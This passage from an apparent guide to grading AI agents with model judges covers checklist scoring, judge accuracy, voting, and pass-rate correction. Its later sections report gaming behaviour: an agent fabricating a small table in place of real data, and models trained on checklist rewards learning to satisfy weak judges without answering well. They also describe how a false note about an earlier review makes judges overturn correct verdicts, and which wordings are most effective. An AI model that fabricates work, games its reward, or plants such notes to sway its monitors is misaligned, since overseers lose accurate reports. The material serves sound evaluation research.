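An *undecided* item does apply, but the judge can't answer it from the available evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch's AutoRubric lets its user drop such items, give them partial credit or count them against the agent. The choice matters a great deal. If the judge can't open the invoice folder, items 2 and 3 of the original six are undecided:

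| Treatment of undecided items | Score of the faulty run |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| Give half credit | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Count them as unmet | 4 of 6, or 67% |

Leaving them out gives the faulty run a perfect score because the judge never saw the evidence against it. Rao and Callison-Burch generally used this setting in their own tests of text, where it may do less harm. Stricter systems count doubt against the agent. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, an item fails unless the agent's work clearly satisfies it, and in *AsymmetryZero* an item fails if a panel of judges is evenly split. Like Sauron's treatment of unresolved items, this can penalize an agent because the judge couldn't see the evidence. Where possible, the run should get a third verdict, "undecided", and a person should look at it.

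### Many small items against one essential one

Under any weighted sum, enough small successes can make up for an essential failure. In *BankerToolBench*, ten nice-to-have items count as much as one critical item. When the benchmark appeared in April 2026, the best model met just over half of the items, but bankers considered none of its work ready for a client.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical advice. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed, in points out of 100. They first scored the answers with a weighted sum, then put the same items into groups that counted only if every item was met. In a third version, each group also had a *failure clause*, a description of a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

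| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so the weighted sum barely reflected the loss of the key recommendation. Grouping stopped padding from raising the score, but deleting the recommendation still didn't lower it much. The failure clauses helped more, though 2.2 points is a small loss for omitting the most important advice in the answer. An essential item should therefore decide the verdict directly.

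Having a model read the whole checklist and give one overall score also reduces the reward for padding. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compared this method with a weighted sum of the items as training rewards for a medical model. The model trained with the weighted sum met 90% of the positive items, compared with 73% for the one trained with a single score, but its answers became about twice as long. It also scored higher on the hard part of HealthBench, 56.2 to 50.5, but after an adjustment for length the single-score model led 31.9 to 3.8. According to the report, this is because extra items eventually stop affecting the judge's overall impression, while a sum keeps rewarding each one.

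Refining the item weights seems to matter less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and their verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. With one judge, a flat list with simple importance weights was the most accurate. With another, a more elaborate weighting scheme raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points.

Items that every agent meets cause a different problem by pushing all the scores closer together. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) removed such items from *Prosa*, a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, along with items that every model failed and items with unreliable verdicts. The average gap between models next to each other in the ranking grew from 2.2 to 3.3 points. Removing items that every agent meets makes sense for ranking models, but not for deciding whether one run is acceptable. Even if every agent tested so far had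 left the original invoices unchanged, the company would still want to know if the next one changed them.

### A default rule

For most agent tasks, required items plus a separate score are the best starting point. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, similarly combines weighted criteria with mandatory checks. The rule has four parts:

1. Before any run, the author marks an item as required if the work would be unusable without it.
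2. A run fails if any required item is unmet, and passes if every required item that applies is met.
3. If no required item is unmet but at least one is undecided, the verdict is "undecided".
4. The weighted share of the other items is reported next to the verdict and can't change it.

On the invoice checklist, items 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 would be required. Item 2 overlaps with item 3 but has to be required too, because every total in the spreadsheet could be correct even if the agent left out a supplier. Items 1 and 5 would go into the separate score, since two rows for one supplier are a nuisance and item 7 already checks the emailed figure. The faulty run fails on items 2, 3 and 7, although it meets the other two required items.

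The list of required items should be short, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With *f* = 0.01, a perfect run on a 104-item checklist passes 90% of the time if ten items are required and 35% of the time if all are.

Other rules suit particular purposes:

- **All items required** works for a short checklist that contains only essentials, such as those in APEX-Agents.
- **A weighted share** is more informative when almost every run fails, or when a developer needs a training signal for partial progress. The developer should then group related items or limit what minor ones can add.
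- **A weighted tree** fits long projects in which the parts have value on their own. It needs a separate check that they work together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, tested seven agent systems on projects with many stages, and all seven scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the average stage.
- **A final model call** is a last resort for work whose requirements interact in ways that nobody can write down beforehand. The developer should keep the item verdicts, so that a person can see when the overall result contradicts them.

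## Setting up the judge and testing it against human graders

A judge's error rates depend on its model, its prompt and the number of items it grades at once. Peng and colleagues tested all three on RuVerBench, their set of 2,458 human-labelled items. Their results help a developer set up a judge, but the developer still has to test it on the work it will grade.

### How well models judge

RuVerBench has 1,615 items about research reports and 843 about the traces of coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens. The traces average 49,400 tokens and run up to 180 turns. Each of 18 models received a report or trace with one item at a time and answered yes or no. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the models, averaged over four types of item.

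| Grader | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People, average of two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges came close to the human average, but the two groups of human graders differed widely on coding traces. The hired annotators scored 94.8 and the researchers' internal group scored 86.2, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also favours the human graders, because the researchers rechecked only the items on which the two groups disagreed, so a mistake that both groups made counted as the correct answer.

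A judge with a good overall score can still be weak on one type of item. On coding traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tool use. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. Small differences between the coding scores mean little because only 145 of the coding items are unmet. That is about 36 per type, so one extra miss lowers the score for that type by about 1.4 points.

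Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge finds evidence for part of an item and marks the whole item as met. On the invoice task, it might find three of the largest supplier's invoices in the total and mark item 2 as met. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the item. It might fail item 4 because the email to the finance manager has no subject line.

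The same model can be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. On coding traces, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and accepted partial reasoning, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

These three models mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on traces, which is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the items both judges got wrong as a share of the items either got wrong, two judges that each erred at random on 8% of items would overlap by only about 4%. Some items are therefore hard for all three, which limits how much a panel of judges can gain from voting.

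### Strict and flexible prompts

Peng and colleagues then gave six judges two variations of the standard prompt. Under the strict version, a judge could answer "yes" only if the work met the item explicitly and completely. Under the flexible version, the judge was instructed to accept equivalent wording. The table shows how many points each version raised or lowered each judge's score, with the best judge of coding traces first.

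| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Traces, flexible | Traces, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. Qwen, the weakest of the six judges, did change the most, and the two weakest gained the most from the strict prompt. But the strongest judge lost 9.2 points with the same prompt, so strong models can be sensitive to it too.

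The exact numbers are also uncertain because this test used only a fifth of RuVerBench. If that fifth had the same mix of items as the full benchmark, it would contain only about 29 unmet coding items, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by almost two points.

A stricter prompt often reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, the banking guidance that Dücker and colleagues wrote for Gandalf raised its recall by 0.024 but lowered its precision by 0.030. A developer should therefore compare prompts on misses and false alarms separately.

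### How many items to grade at once

Grading several items in one call saves money. Peng and colleagues found that this changed accuracy only slightly on research reports. On coding traces, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

Gandalf showed no such loss. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of banking items it graded in one session, using Gemini 3 Flash:

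| Items per session | Unmet F1 | Cost of grading all 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| About 51 | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Gandalf did best with 16 items. Sessions of four cost 2.8 times as much and were no more accurate.

The two results probably differ because the judges read the material differently. In RuVerBench, the judge receives a long trace once and must grade every item in a single answer. Gandalf can go back to the files for each item. Sauron can also return to its sources, and it too gained nothing from a separate session for each item. However, nobody has compared the two ways of reading on the same material, and the banking and coding items also differ in other ways.

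A judge that reads a long trace in one call should therefore grade one item at a time. An agentic judge can start with about 16 items per session. The range in the table is only 0.022, so a team with a tight budget could use larger sessions and lose little. Grading one banking run costs about $0.42 at 51 items per session and $1.07 at 16.

Grouping items that need the same evidence may also speed up grading. Sanayei and colleagues credit it for much of Sauron's speed. Sauron graded ten runs one after another in 17 minutes, while Gandalf, which uses batches of a fixed size, took 71. With eight runs in progress at once, Sauron took 3.6 minutes and Gandalf took 7.8.

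### Which model to use

An expensive or recent model isn't always a better judge. Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf with eight models, grading each checklist in two sessions.

| Model | Unmet F1 | Cost of grading all 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | $45.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
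| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.847 | $7.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.6 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and scored almost the same. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Nano cost only $1.42 more than the cheapest model and scored 0.128 higher. The price per token doesn't predict the total cost, because models differ in how much they read and how long they reason. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 1.5 times as many calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

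On the personal-assistant runs, more expensive models did make fewer errors. Sauron gave 131 wrong verdicts with GPT-5.6 Luna, 96 with Terra and 65 with Sol. But grading the 100 runs cost $7.80 with Luna and $298 with Sol, about 38 times as much for half the errors. Luna may be accurate enough for tracking an average from week to week, but the extra accuracy could be worth the price when a decision depends on a single run.

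The model also affects which errors the judge makes. Sauron made 60 misses and 39 false alarms with Claude Opus 5, compared with 48 misses and 96 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 5. Opus would be the better choice for a long list of required items because it made fewer false alarms.

### Asking more than once

Majority voting can remove some errors. Suppose three judges each give a wrong verdict with probability *e*, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three are, which has probability *e*³. The total is

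3*e*² − 2*e*³.

An error rate of 10% would fall to 2.8%, and one of 20% would fall to 10.4%. If the judges were wrong more than half the time, voting would raise the error rate.

Peng and colleagues asked the same model for several verdicts on each item, with its randomness setting at 1, and took the majority. Voting helped more on coding traces than on reports. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

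The formula overstates the benefit of repeated votes, because a model that misreads an item will often misread it again. Suppose a judge has a 10% error rate. It always gets the same 7% of items wrong, and its other errors are random. Three votes would lower the error rate only to about 7.3%, and no number of votes could bring it below 7%.

Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

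*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. If *r* stayed the same, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21, at which ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies looked at judgements of text, so the correlation may differ for judges of agents. But they show that a unanimous panel can be wrong much more often than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

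*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers about office documents. Any two of these judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of items, so the third often made no difference. A developer can save money by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, because two matching votes already decide the majority verdict.

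When the aim is to compare agents, running each agent more times may be more useful than collecting more votes on each run. Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems and graded every set three times. The standard deviation of a system's score was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large across new answers to the same questions as across repeated gradings of the same answers.

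### A test on the agent's own work

Published scores can't show how well a judge will do on a particular company's invoices. A developer can find out by having people grade a sample of runs:

1. Choose runs from every agent that the judge will grade, and include enough failures to measure misses.
2. Write labelling rules, try them on a small pilot set and clarify the points that cause confusion.
3. Have two people label every item separately, without seeing each other's answers or the judge's.
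4. Have a third person settle the disagreements by going back to the evidence.
5. Use some of the labelled runs to adjust the prompt and keep the others for the final test.
6. Count misses and false alarms for each type of item, and compare the final task verdicts too.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the items.

The runs should come from several agents because a judge can grade one agent's work more accurately than another's. When Peng and colleagues ranked the 18 judges separately for each model that had produced coding traces, the rankings were similar but not identical, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. If an agent rarely fails, the developer can add runs with planted faults, such as an invoice missing from a spreadsheet. The developer should report results on these runs separately, because planted faults are usually easier to find than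 real ones.

To choose annotators for RuVerBench, the researchers gave professional teams a pilot test and hired the most accurate team for each kind of work. Annotators had to flag ambiguous items instead of guessing. The labelling took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per item for both labels and the final check. At the researchers' reference wage of $49 an hour, that is about $10 per item.

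A prompt can fit the examples used to improve it, so the final test needs runs that were kept aside. Sanayei and colleagues developed Sauron on 50 separate runs and stopped changing its prompts before they graded the 100 test runs.

A sample with few failures gives only a rough estimate of the judge's recall. In the earlier 100-item example, recall was 80%, but with only 30 unmet items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Splitting the 30 items by type makes each estimate even less certain, so the report should give counts as well as percentages.

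If only the judge's model or prompt has changed, the developer can repeat the test on the same labelled items. A changed item needs new labels, and a new agent needs its own labelled runs.

Between tests, people can review the verdicts that look least reliable. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) estimates reliability from the explanation the judge has already written. It checks whether each step of the explanation supports the verdict and whether the quotations appear in the source, and it measures how evenly the evidence is split. It learns from human-labelled examples how to turn these signals into a confidence score.

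On three questions about facts and relevance in generated text, the program sent 17.6% to 22.9% of verdicts to people, and these included 71% to 88% of the judge's errors. It did worse than chance on a question about whether the text promised too much, where the judge's explanation gave little to check. It would also miss an error like the overlooked invoice if the judge's explanation were consistent but didn't mention the invoice. People should therefore also review a random sample of confident verdicts.

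Human labels can be wrong or out of date. When Qi and colleagues split one question into stricter checks, the judge's agreement with the labels fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. They reviewed such disagreements and confirmed that 67 labels across their data were outdated. A disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, but it is a reason to recheck the evidence.

### What Sauron and people disagreed about

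Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 verdicts on which Sauron differed from the final human labels:

| Cause | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron read an ordinary item more strictly | 34 | 0 |
| Sauron read an item describing bad behaviour more strictly | 0 | 14 |
| Sauron read an item more leniently | 0 | 6 |
| Sauron misunderstood an item or its condition | 4 | 1 |
| Sauron and people used yes and no in opposite ways | 3 | 0 |
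| Sauron ran out of budget | 2 | 0 |
| Sauron overlooked bad behaviour | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 21 |

Sauron read the item more strictly than people did in 48 of the 65 cases. In one of them, the item required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", so Sauron marked the item as unmet, but people accepted the date without the year. Sauron was also sometimes too lenient. When an item required a report to state debt payments of $2,040, Sauron accepted separate payments of $1,470 and $570 because they add up to that amount, but people wanted the total itself.

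All but three of the disagreements were about what the item meant, not what the evidence showed, so a better search of the files would not have settled them. The author could have settled the billing example by stating whether the year was required. Another item required the agent to recheck some data after a question from the user, but the user never asked the question. A "not applicable" option would have removed that disagreement.

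Items that describe bad behaviour caused 18 of the disagreements. For such an item, "met" means the agent did something wrong, so a verdict that is too harsh on the agent appears in the table as a miss. In three cases, Sauron and the annotators agreed that nothing bad had happened but gave opposite answers.

The 65 disagreements are also close to the number a single human grader would produce. The two annotators disagreed with each other on about 5% of the 2,586 items, or roughly 129. One of them must have differed from the final label on each of these, an average of about 65 per person if the labels they agreed on stayed unchanged. However, Sanayei and colleagues classified their own system's disagreements, and someone else might have called some of the strict readings mistakes.

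### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer has measured the judge's error rates in a test, they can use them to correct the pass rate over many runs. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of truly successful runs that it passes, and its *specificity*, which is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. Both must be measured on task verdicts rather than single checklist items, because the rule that combines the items into a verdict changes the error rates.

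The judge passes some runs correctly and others by mistake, so

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate).

Solving for the true pass rate gives

(observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 60% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. As a check, if about 53 of 100 runs truly succeed, the judge passes about 51 of them and about 9 of the 47 failures, for a total of 60. Swapping sensitivity and specificity would give 73%, so a report should label each one.

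This judge overstates the pass rates of weaker agents, those with a true pass rate below 80%, and understates the pass rates of stronger ones. At exactly 80%, its false passes and false fails cancel out.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate its uncertainty. With *p* for the observed rate, *θ* for the corrected rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the variance is approximately

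[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of runs the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that people labelled. The three terms reflect the limited number of graded runs and the uncertainty in each error rate.

Suppose the 60% comes from 500 runs, and people labelled 100 failures and 100 successes. The 95% interval for the corrected rate of 53% is then about 45% to 61%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 56% to 64%, which excludes the corrected rate. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of runs, the corrected rate would still be uncertain by nearly 6 points in either direction, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 200 labelled runs.

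In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the observed rate is 30%. About 200 labels are then enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is exactly zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, the formula requires nearly 900 labels.

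Dividing the labels well between successes and failures can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten runs of each, then labelling more of whichever contributes more uncertainty. In the example with an observed rate of 60%, their rule gives about four failures for every three successes. Picking runs by the judge's verdicts would distort the error rates unless the calculation allows for it.

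If people have to label runs anyway, they could estimate the pass rate from those labels alone, so a judge is worth adding only if it is accurate enough. When its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even in the best case of a true pass rate of 50%. In the example here, a judge that grades an unlimited number of runs makes the human labels about 40% more informative. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

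*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the comments in each pair were similar. On a labelled sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew new values for both error rates and new samples of whole papers, because comments on the same paper aren't independent. For the same reason, a developer who reports a rate for checklist items should resample whole runs.

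A judge that misses most failures can report a misleadingly low failure rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of agents that handle customers' transactions found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If ten runs had failed and a judge had a 0.2 probability of catching each one, it would report no failures about one time in nine. Without human labels, nobody would know how many failures it had missed.

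### Comparing two agents

The correction can be badly wrong when a developer measures the judge's error rates on one agent and applies them to another. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the new agent has a different pass rate, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case in which the formula fails.

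Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Mistral Large judged the answers, and Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead in several ways:

| Method | Estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one model's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
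| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake worse. Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies every error in the estimates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

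PPI++ starts with the pass rate people gave the human-labelled answers. It then adds part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on those answers. That part is smaller when the judge is worse, so the estimate then relies more on the human labels. PPI++ was the only method in the table that put the right model ahead, although it overestimated the lead.

The judge did better in mathematics than in biology, Fiedler's other main example. Its *J* in mathematics was similar for both models, and their accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Using the same error rates for both models still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, and the interval excluded zero. A small difference between two agents can therefore come entirely from the judge, even when the usual warning signs are absent.

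Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, before comparing corrected scores. A developer comparing two agents would therefore need to label some runs from each. If *J* is low for either agent, the developer should compare the agents on human grades alone or make a weaker claim.

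## Biased judges and agents trained to satisfy them

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge passed a run but later failed the same run, despite confirming that the agent had sorted the files. The only change was one false sentence about an earlier review, added to the judge's instructions.

### A false note about an earlier review

In the study, four judges with tools each graded about 980 finished runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and three parts of AJ-Bench (databases, files and web research), and the datasets' own checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge graded every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded the run three more times with a note that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite conclusion.

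| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if the note is always false | Accuracy if the note always contradicts the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

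The last column is higher because a note that contradicts the judge also corrects some wrong verdicts.

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note was always false. The study's headline figure is that the note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average when all five datasets count equally. The rate was higher for some combinations of judge and dataset, such as Qwen on database tasks, where it reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts.

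Sonnet looks much more robust, but it also produced the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench runs, so its verdicts on them may be biased towards its own work. It reversed 5% of its correct verdicts on those two datasets and 21% on the other three.

Some verdicts would have changed without any note, because judges aren't fully consistent. The experiment didn't repeat the grading without the note, so the number is unknown. This uncertainty matters little for Opus's 38%, but it matters more for a milder note in which someone admits to having only skimmed the run. That note reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

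### How the judges went wrong

A panel of three models compared each reversed verdict with the judge's earlier grading of the same run and assigned one of three causes.

In *over-trust*, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database. It then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the run as failed.

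In *hallucination*, the judge invents support for the note. In one case, an agent sorted nine files by size, and the judge measured them and found all nine in the right folders. The judge then decided that the agent had worked on a backup and left the real files untouched, although its own check had shown that the sorted folder was the one under evaluation.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops checking too early. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. When the judge was given a note saying the work was finished, it never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. Without the note, it counted the rows in those tables and gave a rating of 25%.

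Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly. These shares cover up to eight kinds of judgement, including graded ones such as completeness. To check the panel's labels, three people labelled 97 reversed pass-or-fail verdicts without seeing them. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The panel agreed with them on 74% of the cases but found invention almost three times as often as they did.

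More tools wouldn't fix a judge that already has the right answer and then changes it. Telling it to look harder might not help either, since the Claude judges reversed more verdicts when they took more steps. The extra steps may not have caused the reversals, though, because difficult runs may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### The note's direction and wording

On four of the five datasets, false notes saying a run had failed reversed a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes saying it had succeeded. On file tasks, for example, the notes reversed 50% of correct passes and 18% of correct fails. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, with 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails reversed. The researchers suggest that a passing test makes it harder to convince a judge that a run failed.

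To study the wording, they gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of possible error types, and asked which ones each run contained. They then added a note claiming the run contained all of them. Each percentage is the share of initially unmarked types that Sonnet marked as present after they added the note.

| Feature of the note | Strongest effect | Weakest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A domain expert, 80% | An earlier model judge, 38% |
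| Certainty | "Definitely", 62% | "Possibly", 22% |
| Purpose | States that the errors are present, 65% | Asks the judge to check for them, 22% |
| Position | In the judge's system instructions, 77% | In five messages scattered through the trace, 34% |

Because these runs had really failed, some of the extra errors may have been genuine, so the percentages measure how much the note influenced the judge, not how often it misled the judge. Still, if a team screens runs with a cheap judge and passes its verdicts to a better one, the first judge's mistakes will probably influence the second.

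### Warnings and citations

The researchers tried four ways to reduce the note's influence on Sonnet. The last column of this table is calculated for a judge that would get 75 of 100 runs right without a note, assuming the note always contradicts the judge's verdict.

| Protection | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
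| Warn the judge not to rely on earlier reviews | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Require specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Add grading rules drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Have a second pass audit each fail | 16% | 29% | 70 |

The one-line warning worked best. It prevented 13 harmful reversals for every 100 correct verdicts, but also prevented 18 useful corrections for every 100 wrong ones. It still did more good than harm because the judge starts with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it would counter, so it might work less well against other kinds.

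Requiring evidence prevented only 2 reversals per 100 and lost 11 corrections, so the judge did slightly worse than with no protection. There was no separate check that the verdict followed from the evidence. A check like Sauron's might catch a judge that defers after a correct finding, but Sauron's fault tests altered the agents' runs, not the judge's instructions.

The researchers argue against hiding all earlier reviews from a judge, because a review can prompt a useful check. In one case, a review led the judge to look for an archived copy of a blocked web page, where it found that the agent's claim was false. About a third of the corrections came from new checks like this one, 38% from rereading the same evidence, and 29% from deferring to a review that happened to be right.

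A team can keep most of this benefit by having the judge grade the run before anyone compares its verdict with the earlier review. If the two differ, a person can recheck the evidence. The judge's input should leave out earlier verdicts, reviewers' comments, scores from other judges and predictions about the outcome. It can include reference values, because the judge needs them to answer the item. For example, a team can ask the judge "Does the email give 8,400 as the total?", but the judge's instructions should not include a remark that agents usually miss the invoice of 31 March.

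### Checklist scores as training rewards

In a benchmark, a judge's mistake produces one wrong grade. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each task, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge regularly credits answers for something they don't contain, training makes such answers more common.

Checklist rewards can nevertheless improve a model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 user requests and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A larger model scored each item, with help from programs on items that code could check. The trained model improved on all five benchmarks, including InFoBench, where its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same larger model graded the training answers without a checklist, training lowered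 the score from 78.1 to 76.1.

Early in the project, some trained models wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers made every checklist also require the response to address the request directly and without unnecessary material.

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared checklist-based rewards with an overall score from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a checklist. The best checklist version, in which the judge read all the items and then gave one score, did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because the test has known answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from answers that suited that judge.

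### Training against a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's checklist score can differ from the quality of its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The reward was the weighted share of checklist items met.

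Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers to 300 questions outside the training set. The panel had no influence on the training. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the items that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check but that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited items that the whole panel rejected |
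|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

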